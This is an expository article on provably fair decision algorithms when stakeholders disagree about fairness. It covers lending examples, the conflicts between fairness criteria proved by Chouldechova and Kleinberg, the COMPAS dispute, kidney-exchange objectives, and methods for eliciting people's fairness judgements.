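# Provably fair algorithms when stakeholders disagree about what is fair

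## What it means to disagree about fairness

A provably fair algorithm is a decision procedure with a mathematical proof about how it treats the people it affects. Banks use algorithms to approve loans, courts to estimate which defendants will be arrested again, transplant services to rank patients for organs, and charities to decide where to send donated food. Such a proof requires an exact definition of fair treatment, and stakeholders often disagree about what that definition should be. Some researchers address this disagreement by drawing on computer science, economics and social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision). They try to learn what each party thinks is fair, write those views in a form a computer can use, and prove how far the final decisions can depart from them.

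A small lending example illustrates most of the difficulty. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from neighbourhood A and 100 from neighbourhood B. In A, 60 of the applicants would repay a loan, and in B, 40 would. The lender has only an imperfect score to predict who would repay. The applicants are the decision subjects, the people about whom the algorithm decides. Stakeholders are all those with a recognised say in how the lender decides, and here they include the applicants, the regulator and the lender's own credit officers. A stakeholder's fairness notion is what that person counts as fair. The decision rule is the function that turns an application into a yes or a no, sometimes partly at random.

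Each party favours a different rule. All three rules use the same score and differ only in the cut-off for each neighbourhood. The figures are made up, and each cell gives A first and B second.

| Rule favoured by | Loans approved | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Approved borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 50 / 50 | 27% / 15% | 15% / 27% | 88% / 68% |
| Applicants | 56 / 44 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 86% / 73% |
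| Credit officers | 65 / 30 | 13% / 40% | 33% / 10% | 80% / 80% |

The regulator wants equal approval rates in A and B. The applicants care about mistakes, above all about people who would have repaid being refused a loan. The credit officers think an approval should carry the same risk wherever the borrower lives. Each can object to something in the other rows. Under the officers' rule, 40 per cent of the good borrowers in B get no loan, compared with 13 per cent in A. Under the regulator's rule, nearly a third of the people in B who get a loan default on it, which hurts them as well as the lender.

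### Criteria for groups and for persons

Researchers turn notions like these into fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions that a decision rule can meet or fail. In the criteria, G is the neighbourhood, S is the score, Y = 1 means that a person would repay, and D = 1 means an approval. P(A | B) is the probability of A among the people for whom B is true.

Demographic parity, which also goes by the name of statistical parity, is the regulator's condition. Both groups have the same approval rate:

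P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Equal false positive and false negative rates are what the applicants want. Among people who would default, the chance of approval is the same in both groups, and among people who would repay, so is the chance of refusal:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

A "positive" here is an approval, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. In criminal justice, a positive is instead a prediction of high risk, so a false positive is a person labeled high risk who would not have reoffended.

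Predictive parity is the credit officers' condition. Among the people approved, the same share repays in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Calibration applies the same idea to the score itself, before anyone has set a cut-off. At every score value s, people from both groups repay equally often:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version of calibration, in which about 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group must also have a positive outcome. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still fail the similar criterion of predictive parity at a given cut-off. If the approved applicants in A mostly have very high scores while those in B are just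 above the cut-off, the approved borrowers in A will repay more often, even though each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups.

These conditions are all forms of group fairness, which compares averages between groups. Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Individual and Group Fairness* that an average can look right while particular people fare badly. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes that a cut-off in credit scoring can put two applicants in the same predicted class even when their probabilities of denial are very different.

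Individual fairness compares persons instead. Its usual form requires that similar people receive similar treatment. If h(x) is the probability that the rule approves person x, and d(x, x′) measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of lending, the condition is

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

Two applicants at distance 0.05 may then differ by at most five percentage points in their chance of a loan. The formula is only as good as the distance measure d, which someone has to supply. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) calls the question of where this measure comes from one of the main obstacles to adopting individual fairness since Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012.

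### Three kinds of disagreement

People can disagree over which individuals a lender should treat alike. Suppose two applicants have equal incomes, but one has ten years of credit history and the other has one because she moved to the country recently. A credit officer may consider them different risks, while the newcomer may see two people with the same means. Jung and colleagues allow for this by letting each stakeholder judge pairs of people separately, without requiring stakeholders to agree. When they tried the method on 43 people, the judgements varied widely. Some disagreements go beyond who counts as similar. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how lay people assess a credit model, one participant thought applicants with good and bad credit should have the same chance of a favourable result.

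Stakeholders also disagree about which group statistic should be equal, or whether group statistics matter at all. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) report in *EARN Fairness* that, in earlier work on loans, data scientists preferred group fairness while domain experts looked mainly to individual fairness. They also report that in child welfare, people in the same role split between demographic parity and equal error rates. Individuals can also apply more than one criterion. In *I think this is fair*, 20 participants switched criteria depending on which feature of the applicants they had in mind, and 10 of them used three.

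Regulators also disagree about fairness, both with one another and with their own past positions. US agencies long accepted statistical evidence of unintended discrimination in lending. The legal doctrine, disparate impact, covers practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. It is looser than demographic parity because a gap in approval rates is not enough to establish a violation. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) dropped the doctrine under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders now face claims under that law only where there is evidence of intentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21, and two organisations sued to overturn it on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending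 Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from lawyers on the plaintiffs' side. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that disparate impact still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and in some state laws. A national lender's car loan can therefore meet the federal standard of fairness and violate a state's.

The remaining kind of disagreement is over how to spread benefits. Suppose the lender can run its programme in one of three ways, and that a common scale measures how much each neighbourhood gains. A concentrated programme gives A 10 units and B 1, a level programme gives each of them 4, and a mixed programme gives A 7 and B 3. All three are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available alternative makes one neighbourhood better off without making the other worse off. To choose among them one needs a social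 welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome from how well each party fares:

- The total, u(A) + u(B), favours the concentrated programme, with 11 units against 10 and 8.
- Maximin, which picks the option with the highest min(u(A), u(B)), favours the level programme, where the worse-off party has 4.
- Nash welfare, u(A) × u(B), favours the mixed programme, with 21 against 16 and 10.

Stakeholders who agree on every fact about this lender, and on who resembles whom, can still part ways here.

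### The COMPAS dispute

The disagreement over group statistics became public in 2016 through COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe sold to American courts. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another offence. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked them against arrest records for the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the error rates for 7,214 defendants, counting every score above "low" as higher risk. Among defendants with no new offence on record, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, the tool had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants low risk.

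Northpointe defended COMPAS on the basis of predictive parity. By ProPublica's own figures, defendants with higher-risk scores went on to reoffend at similar rates: 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants. Flores and colleagues argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and did not show racial bias. They preferred to test for calibration, and COMPAS passed that test.

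Part of the dispute was about method. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the gap in false positives grew when only "high" scores were counted, with the rate for Black defendants three times the rate for white defendants. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found an error in how ProPublica had built its dataset. The error inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding stood.

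The parties disagreed about which question to ask when judging whether a tool is fair. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, which is the false positive rate. A judge looking at a high score wants to know the chance that the defendant will reoffend. In the data Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of black and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. She and Kleinberg and colleagues independently proved that, with rates that far apart, an imperfect tool cannot make both chances equal across the two groups. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes a legal scholar who objects that most researchers do not measure racial bias by false positive rates, but a defendant has no particular reason to defer to researchers' habits. Both sides also relied on arrest records, so neither criterion could reveal whether the police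 had arrested the two groups equally often for the same conduct.

### What a proof of fairness covers

Building an algorithm for people who disagree takes four steps.

1. Elicit. Someone asks the stakeholders for their notions or observes their choices. Jung and colleagues hold that people often cannot put their idea of fairness into words but can recognise a fair or unfair case, so they use pairwise comparisons: should Bob be at least as likely as Alice to get a loan?
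2. Represent. The answers become a mathematical object, such as a list of constraints or a utility for each party.
3. Choose. An aggregation rule turns several parties' notions into one decision or one decision rule. An alternative is to give officials a portfolio, a small set of solutions that contains a nearly optimal one for every objective in some class, and let them pick.
4. Check. The designers compare the result with what the stakeholders asked for, by proof, on data or by going back to the people.

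"Provably fair" refers to a theorem at the last of these steps, which bounds how far the output can depart from the elicited notions under certain assumptions. Jung and colleagues give an example of such a bound. Suppose a stakeholder wants Bob to have at least Alice's chance of a loan, and the rule approves Alice 80 per cent of the time and Bob 50 per cent. The gap is 30 percentage points, so with a tolerance of 10 points, the excess violation is 20. The algorithm looks for the most accurate rule that keeps the average excess under a chosen cap, weighting each constraint by the share of stakeholders who hold it. The theorem extends the bound, within a margin of error, from the people in the training data to new people from the same population. It assumes access to a subroutine that solves ordinary classification problems, but the researchers used a heuristic instead in their experiments.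 Because the cap applies to an average, a particular Bob can still do much worse than a particular Alice, most easily when few stakeholders hold the constraint.

Other theorems bound approximation factors or regret. An approximation factor limits how far a solution can fall short of the best one under a given objective. For example, a factor of 0.9 for Nash welfare means the solution achieves at least 90 per cent of the highest attainable product of utilities. Regret measures how much worse an algorithm's choice is than the best choice by some standard, in one decision or added up over time. Awasthi and colleagues study a system that receives complaints and repeatedly decides which of several incompatible criteria to satisfy. They prove that, when complaints follow stable probabilities, the system's average cost of complaints per round approaches that of the best policy. However, an unfair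 decision adds nothing to this cost if the person affected doesn't complain.

None of these theorems proves that the fairness notions were right, or that the right people supplied them. If the lender asks only its credit officers, the proof still holds, but the applicants gain nothing from it. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and a bound on how far a decision rule departs from someone's answers doesn't show whether those answers should have determined the rule.

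The research therefore needs several kinds of evidence. Theorems show what follows from stated assumptions. Controlled experiments show how people's answers change when researchers vary the question, while interviews and group negotiation show the reasons people give and what they will concede to one another. Tests on data show how a rule would have treated past cases. Systems in use show what happens once an institution acts on the rule, but seldom what would have happened otherwise.

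## Theorems on when fairness definitions conflict

A lender's credit officers may want predictive parity while its applicants want equal error rates. If groups of applicants repay at different rates, it is mathematically impossible to satisfy both, except in a few special cases.

### Equal precision against equal error rates

Chouldechova proved this for yes-or-no decisions with a single equation. Four quantities describe how a rule works within one group:

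- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who would repay.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of approved people who would repay.
- FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates: the shares of good borrowers refused and of would-be defaulters approved.

If the group has N people, pN of them would repay, and the lender approves (1 − FNR) × pN of those. Among the people it approves, good borrowers and defaulters stand in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV. The number of defaulters it approves is therefore

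(1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × pN

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who would default gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds that a member of the group would repay, which do not depend on the lender's rule. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are rules that make the right-hand side zero, either because no defaulter gets a loan (PPV = 1) or because no good borrower does (FNR = 1).

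Here is an example with invented figures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay | 60 | 60 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 45 | 45 |
| Would default and get a loan | 15 | 15 |
| Precision | 45/60 = 75% | 45/60 = 75% |
| False negative rate | 15/60 = 25% | 15/60 = 25% |
| False positive rate | 15/40 = 37.5% | 15/140 = 10.7% |

The lender makes the same number of good loans in both groups, and the same number of bad loans. The false positive rates differ only because B contains 100 more people who would default. To lower A's false positive rate to 10.7 per cent while keeping A's precision at 75 per cent, the equation implies that the lender must refuse 79 per cent of A's good borrowers, up from 25 per cent. If the lender instead raises B's rate to 37.5 per cent and still lends to the same 45 good borrowers in B, B's precision drops to 46 per cent.

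Chouldechova also calculates the effect of such a gap when a positive decision is a high-risk label that lengthens a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average sentences equals the added term multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the rates above and a label that adds 12 months, such people in A would serve 3.2 months more on average than those in B. In the COMPAS data, precision was about equal for the two groups at every cut-off from 4 upwards, so moving the cut-off within that range could not have removed the imbalance in errors.

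### Calibrated scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in the stricter sense given earlier: a share v of the people with score v would repay.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would default have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.

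All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof needs one equation per group. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of good borrowers. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's scores add up to the number of its members who would repay: ten people with a score of 0.7 contribute seven points and seven good borrowers. In a group with base rate p, then,

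(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If the base rates differ, so do the odds p/(1 − p), and the same x and y can satisfy both equations only when y = 1 and x = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every good borrower must score 1 and every defaulter 0. Any less accurate score must violate at least one of the fairness conditions. In the example, if good borrowers average 0.7 in both groups, calibration requires defaulters to average 0.45 in A and 0.13 in B.

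Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Incompatibility* that this argument uses only each group's total score, so the conflict arises even if calibration holds only on average. It also doesn't matter how the scores were produced. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a panel of human judges faces the same limit as an algorithm. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies all three conditions, but that score doesn't help anyone choose between applicants.

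The regulator's criterion, demographic parity, conflicts with both of the others when base rates differ. The true positive rate, TPR, is 1 − FNR. If both groups have the same error rates, a group with base rate p has an approval rate of FPR + p(TPR − FPR), so the gap in approvals is the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. This gap disappears only if the lender approves good and bad borrowers equally often. Calibrated scores also conflict with parity because they average to each group's base rate. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, therefore recommends checking for unequal base rates before relying on parity, which many legal and professional frameworks have adopted.

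### The Pokémon theorem

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that any finite list of fairness criteria misses at least one, so no such list can certify fairness. An auditor therefore cannot get round these conflicts by testing more criteria and requiring a pass on each.

The theorem is mainly about criteria that compare the average of some quantity in two groups. Suppose applicants have low, middle or high incomes, coded 1, 2 and 3. Group A divides 30/40/30 per cent among the three levels and group B divides 40/20/40. Average income is 2 in both groups, but a lender that approves only applicants with middle incomes would approve 40 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. Comparing the share of middle incomes as well would reveal the difference. The average and the middle-income share together determine the whole distribution when there are three income levels, but no finite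 list of such criteria does so when the data can take infinitely many values.

The general proof uses the same idea. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the two groups' data as a vector δ in a space with enough dimensions that δ is zero only if the groups' distributions are identical. Each criterion is also a vector, and it measures no difference when it is perpendicular to δ. Suppose δ is not zero but every criterion on the list is perpendicular to it. Then δ/‖δ‖ is a further criterion that measures a nonzero difference, ‖δ‖. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when the base rates are equal.

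This result relies on a very demanding definition of fairness, under which the groups' data must not differ in any way. Few stakeholders ask for that, and an auditor can still verify the criteria they do ask for. A criterion missing from the list may concern a difference nobody minds, and Matsui Smola and Smola say that whether it matters depends on the application. Their framework covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and it leaves out individual fairness. Longer lists also detect more of the difference between groups. In tests on three datasets, a well-chosen list left only a tenth of the squared difference undetected after 2 criteria on COMPAS, 12 on a standard income dataset and 30 on Californian census data.

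### How close a compromise can come

Exact fairness may be more than stakeholders need. Matsui Smola and Smola calculate how nearly a rule can satisfy the regulator and the applicants together. Let ε be the gap in approval rates between groups and ρ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In each group,

ε + ρ ≥ |p(A) − p(B)| × |TPR − FPR|

The last factor measures how well the rule separates good borrowers from bad ones. In the earlier lending example, the base rates differ by 20 points and the applicants' preferred rule has a TPR 60 points above its FPR, so its two gaps must add up to at least 12 points. They add up to exactly 12, and the whole gap is in approval rates. Under the regulator's rule, the gap of about 12 points is in error rates instead.

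To get below 12 points, the lender has to become worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. It could apply the applicants' rule to a random half of the applications and refuse the rest. This would halve the approval gap to 6 points and the difference in approval rates between good and bad borrowers to 30. It is the best available trade by the formula, but it means refusing half the applicants without looking at their records.

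Matsui Smola and Smola computed the frontier on the same three datasets. Methods that try to remove group information from the data mostly fell well short of it, while rules with a separate randomised cut-off for each group reached it. In all 30 trials, making error rates exactly equal reduced predictive power only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about precision and error rates, arguing in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners seldom need exact equality. They show, by calculation and on five real datasets, that allowing small gaps between groups leaves many usable models even when base rates differ moderately. Chouldechova's equation shows how this can happen. Suppose 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another would repay, and the lender refuses half the good borrowers in each. If precision is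 80 per cent in the first group and 77 per cent in the second, the false positive rates are 12.5 and 10 per cent, so no gap exceeds three points. If the base rates are instead 60 and 30 per cent, and the lender still refuses half the good borrowers and has 80 per cent precision in the first group, making the larger gap as small as possible still leaves gaps of nearly 10 points in both precision and false positive rates.

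Bell and colleagues also found that compromise is often easier when the lender has few loans to give. However, a lender that approves hardly anyone has false positive rates near zero in both groups, so the gap between the rates is small in percentage points even if one rate is several times the other.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that scores can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem does not quantify "nearly", but a bound by Matsui Smola and Smola does. For a calibrated score, at least one of the two balance conditions must fail by at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the average distance between a person's score and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. If that distance is 0.4, a 10-point difference in base rates requires a gap of at least 0.04 in average scores, and a 30-point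 difference requires at least 0.12. Any compromise between the conditions must therefore allow a larger gap when the groups' base rates differ more.

Researchers disagree about whether to seek a compromise between conflicting fairness criteria. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) found that calibration is compatible with at most one relaxed error-rate condition. Meeting even that condition required replacing the model's scores for randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group with the group's base rate. The paper recommended pursuing one goal. Zehlike and colleagues reply that the law rarely ranks these criteria and that decision makers are usually expected to balance conflicting rights, so meeting one criterion in full could be unlawful.

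FAIM, a method by Zehlike and colleagues, lets a decision maker set a weight for each of Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions. For each group, it computes three corrected score distributions, one per condition, and uses the weights to find a distribution between them. It then moves each person's score to the matching place in that distribution. For small, well-secured loans, Zehlike and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.5 on calibration, 0.35 on balance among people who would repay and 0.15 on balance among people who would default, because a wrongful refusal does more harm there than a default. For large loans with little collateral, they would give balance among people who would default more weight than balance among people who would repay.

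Zehlike and colleagues first tested FAIM on 100,000 simulated loan applicants, using a model that refused 99 per cent of the creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group. Weighting the three fairness conditions equally cut this to 45 per cent and raised overall accuracy from 85 to 88 per cent. Calibration alone raised accuracy by about as much, so the gain came largely from repairing a bad model and does not show that compromising between the conditions never reduces accuracy. On the COMPAS data, FAIM changed the risk label only for people with a score of 5. The original predictions for this group were so poor that they advised abandoning the model: "It seems futile to change random guessing into fair random guessing." FAIM also lacks a guarantee that would make it provably fair. Zehlike and colleagues did not see any mixture of weights worsen the results on all three conditions, but they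 could not rule it out.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) changes the problem by requiring calibration for the score but equal error rates for the decisions based on it. Both can hold because they apply to different outputs. This would satisfy credit officers who want a score to mean the same thing in every group, but not those who want approved borrowers to repay at equal rates across groups, because Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions.

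Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop the assumption that base rates are fixed. In their model, people choose how to behave partly in response to the reward or penalty attached to a decision. The institution first equalises error rates by adding randomness to its decisions, then adjusts the rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike. Base rates are then equal, so precision is equal too. However, the same decision may have different consequences for different groups, such as a larger fine for one group. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income. They prove that the institution can sometimes keep consequences equal as well, but not in general.

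### When distributive objectives agree

People who favour total benefit, maximin or Nash welfare can also want different outcomes, but in some problems they would all choose the same one. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) gives conditions under which this happens. In a kidney exchange, each patient comes with a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. Two such pairs can swap donors, and three can exchange in a ring. When several plans are possible, the programme can draw one by lottery, and an objective scores the lottery by each pair's chance of inclusion.

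Chang and colleagues compare the total of these chances with Nash welfare, leximin and the Gini coefficient. Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the next worst-off person, and so on upwards. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone has the same chance. They prove that one lottery is best under all of these objectives, and under any symmetric concave function of the chances, if two conditions hold:

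- Every acceptable plan includes the same number of pairs, and that number is the largest possible.
- Coverage is submodular. If v(S) is the most pairs from a set S that a plan can include, then v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for any sets S and T. In other words, adding a pair to a large set raises the number a plan can include by no more than adding it to a smaller set within it.

Under these conditions, some lottery gives the k worst-placed pairs at least as high a combined chance as any other lottery could, for every k. Everyone who favours equality to any degree will choose it. Exchanges limited to two-way swaps, with as many swaps as possible, meet both conditions. For instance, if one pair can swap with either of two others, every such plan includes two pairs, so the total is the same however the programme chooses between the two others. Tossing a fair coin between them is best by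 Nash welfare, leximin and the Gini coefficient.

Fairness definitions can conflict when three-way rings are allowed, because plans can then differ in how many pairs receive transplants. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, pairs 1 and 2 can swap, or pairs 2, 3 and 4 can form a ring. Pair 2 gets a transplant either way. If x is the chance of choosing the ring, pair 1 has a chance of 1 − x and pairs 3 and 4 have a chance of x each. The expected total is 2 + x, which is highest at x = 1. Nash welfare is (1 − x)x², which is highest at x = 2/3. Leximin maximizes the smaller of 1 − x and x, which gives x = 1/2.

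| Objective | Chance of the ring | Pair 1's chance | Chance for pairs 3 and 4 | Average transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Nash welfare | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.67 |
| Leximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Gini | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

The Gini coefficient gives the same answer as leximin here, but in a second example it gives the same answer as the total. Stakeholders therefore cannot assume that two objectives that give the same answer in one case will do so in another.

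In transplant exchanges, the conflict reduces the number of transplants by only a limited amount. Chang and colleagues prove that for every pair that can take part in a two-way or three-way exchange, some plan includes that pair and covers at most three fewer pairs than the largest plan. They also built 25 test cases of 200 pairs each from the records of an American exchange programme. In about half of them, plans at most one pair short of the maximum were enough to give every such pair some chance of being included.

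### Which criterion should yield

Stakeholders can check the conditions in these theorems before they start to argue. If base rates are equal, or every plan helps the same number of people, one solution may satisfy everyone. If neither condition holds, a better algorithm can narrow the gaps but cannot close all of them, and someone with a reasonable claim will get less than they asked for.

The mathematics does not determine who that should be. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation, and Penn and Patty explain why the criteria themselves cannot supply one. An error rate counts mistakes without recording whose mistakes matter or how much harm each one does. In the example, the lender approves 37.5 per cent of the applicants in group A who would default and 10.7 per cent of those in group B. Someone who thinks default ruins the borrower will see this as a serious wrong to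 group A, while someone who sees default mainly as the bank's loss may think A's defaulters have been lucky. Both can accept every number in the table. To decide between them, a lender would need to know what happens to people after they default and whose losses it ought to count.

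## Algorithms that learn a person's notion of fairness

A lender can ask the people concerned whose losses should count. Few of them could answer with a formula, so researchers have devised questions that need no mathematics and algorithms that turn the answers into something a computer can apply. The questions may be about pairs of applicants, whole decision rules or decisions an official has already made. A single answer reveals little, so each method requires many questions or strong assumptions about the form of the person's notion of fairness.

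### Judgements about pairs of people

Jung and colleagues show a stakeholder two people, such as the loan applicants Alice and Bob, and offer four answers:

- The rule must treat Alice and Bob alike.
- Alice must do at least as well as Bob.
- Bob must do at least as well as Alice.
- The rule may treat them differently in any way.

A demand that Bob do at least as well as Alice, meaning that he have at least as high a chance of approval, becomes the ordered pair (Alice, Bob). A demand for equal treatment becomes two pairs, (Alice, Bob) and (Bob, Alice), and an answer that allows any difference adds no pairs. Each stakeholder's set of pairs need not be consistent. Someone may want the rule to treat Alice like Bob and Bob like Carol without wanting it to treat Alice like Carol.

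Stakeholders can demand that Alice do no worse than someone else, but not that she get a loan. Getting the decisions right is left to the algorithm. Jung and colleagues defend this division by separating fairness from justice. They cite Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after the Columbia University protests of the 1960s that the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else.

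In symbols, γ is the tolerance for each pair and η the cap on the average excess. Let h(i) be the probability that the rule approves person i, w(i, j) the share of stakeholders who demand that j do at least as well as i, and N the number of pairs in the questionnaire. The algorithm chooses h, and an allowance α(i, j) ≥ 0 for each pair, to

minimise the error rate of h

subject to h(i) − h(j) ≤ γ + α(i, j) for every pair,

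and (1/N) × Σ w(i, j) α(i, j) ≤ η

The allowance covers whatever part of a gap exceeds γ.

A rule that gives everyone the same chance of a loan always meets these conditions, since every gap is then zero. Even opposite demands are therefore compatible. If a credit officer wants Alice to do at least as well as Bob and a newcomer wants the reverse, the rule can satisfy both by treating them alike. The conflict shows up as lost accuracy. Suppose Alice would repay and Bob would default. The expected number of mistakes on the two of them is

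(1 − h(Alice)) + h(Bob) = 1 − (h(Alice) − h(Bob))

If one applicant would repay a loan and another would default, treating them equally produces one mistake on average, the same as tossing a coin for each. A tolerance of γ = 0.1 reduces this only to 0.9. A lender can keep adding demands for equal treatment and the problem will always have a solution, but its predictions will get worse until, at the extreme, it ignores the applicants' records.

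The weights w(i, j) make a demand count more when more stakeholders share it. Suppose there are 50 stakeholders, γ = 0 and η = 0.02, and one stakeholder makes demands that nobody else shares. Each of her demands has a weight of 1/50, or 0.02, and no allowance needs to exceed 1, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than that. Even if she made a demand about every pair and the rule violated all of them completely, the weighted average would be at most 0.02, which is within the cap η. The algorithm can therefore ignore her, provided that violations of other people's demands do not use up the cap. If five of the 50 made the same demands about every pair, the cap would limit the average violation to 20 percentage points. If η is zero, one person's demand binds as tightly as a unanimous one. The proof holds for either value of η, so whoever chooses it decides whether a lone objector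 has a veto or no influence.

To solve the problem, Jung and colleagues set up a game between a learner, which chooses a decision rule, and an opponent, which sets a penalty for each violation. If the current rule favours Alice over Bob when someone has demanded otherwise, the opponent raises the penalty for that violation. The learner then loses more by approving Alice and less by approving Bob. In each round, the learner uses standard learning software to solve an ordinary classification problem in which mistakes are weighted differently for different people. The final rule picks at random among the rules from all the rounds.

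If the software always finds the best answer, the result is provably within a chosen margin of the optimum. In theory, a narrow margin can require many rounds, such as about 160 million for 1,000 training cases, an error rate within 2 points of the best and violations within 5 points of their limits. In the experiments, which used a heuristic, a typical run had settled after 1,000 rounds.

The theorem that extends the bound to new people requires enough people and pairs for the complexity of the rules the learner can choose from. Once there are enough, the chance that the average violation in the population differs much from the average among the sampled pairs falls exponentially.

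Jung and colleagues tried the method on 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data, along with their age, sex, race and criminal record but not whether they had reoffended. The students said only whether a rule should treat the two defendants alike, so the study did not test one-way demands. The researchers fitted a separate rule to each student's demands, setting η to zero and varying γ.

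For some students, a small loss of accuracy removed most of the unfairness they saw. For others, the trade-off was no better than replacing some of the model's predictions with random ones. At γ = 0.3, students who made more demands tended to get less accurate rules (correlation about 0.69). The content of the demands also mattered, since error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points among students who made about 16 demands. The best unconstrained rule was wrong 32 per cent of the time and the worst constrained rule 50 per cent. A rule predicting that nobody would reoffend would have met every demand and been wrong only 46 per cent of the time, so the worst results partly reflect the heuristic.

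When the researchers also pooled all 1,432 constraints, the algorithm could match the accuracy of the unconstrained rule while violating the average constraint by about 25 per cent. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. An algorithm with a loose enough cap would disregard those constraints and the students who had asked for them.

None of the students had a stake in COMPAS. The study shows how much people's demands can vary, both in content and in how much accuracy is lost by meeting them. It does not test the theorem about new cases, because the researchers measured each rule on the same data they had fitted it to.

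### Comparisons between decision rules

Someone who cares about groups may have no opinion on Alice and Bob. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, ask instead which of two classifiers the person prefers, given the error rates of each in every group. They assume that the person is minimising a cost. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, it has the form

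cost = (1 − λ)(a₁FPR + a₂FNR) + λ(b₁|FPR(A) − FPR(B)| + b₂|FNR(A) − FNR(B)|)

The weights a₁ and a₂ measure how bad each kind of error is overall, b₁ and b₂ measure how bad a gap between the groups is for each kind of error, and λ sets the trade-off between errors and gaps. The algorithm has to infer all five from the person's choices.

In the earlier lending example, the officers' rule approves 19 defaulters and refuses 24 good borrowers, while the applicants' rule makes 20 mistakes of each kind. Suppose a stakeholder thinks approving a defaulter is nine times as bad as refusing a good borrower. If she ignores gaps in error rates between the neighbourhoods, she will slightly prefer the officers' rule. But under that rule the two error rates differ between the neighbourhoods by 23 and 27 points, and under the applicants' rule they are equal. If she weights the two gaps equally, any λ above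 about 0.02 reverses her choice.

The formula can express what the applicants want, since they care about error rates, but not the regulator's notion, because a gap in approval rates is not a weighted sum of gaps in error rates when base rates differ. It cannot express predictive parity either.

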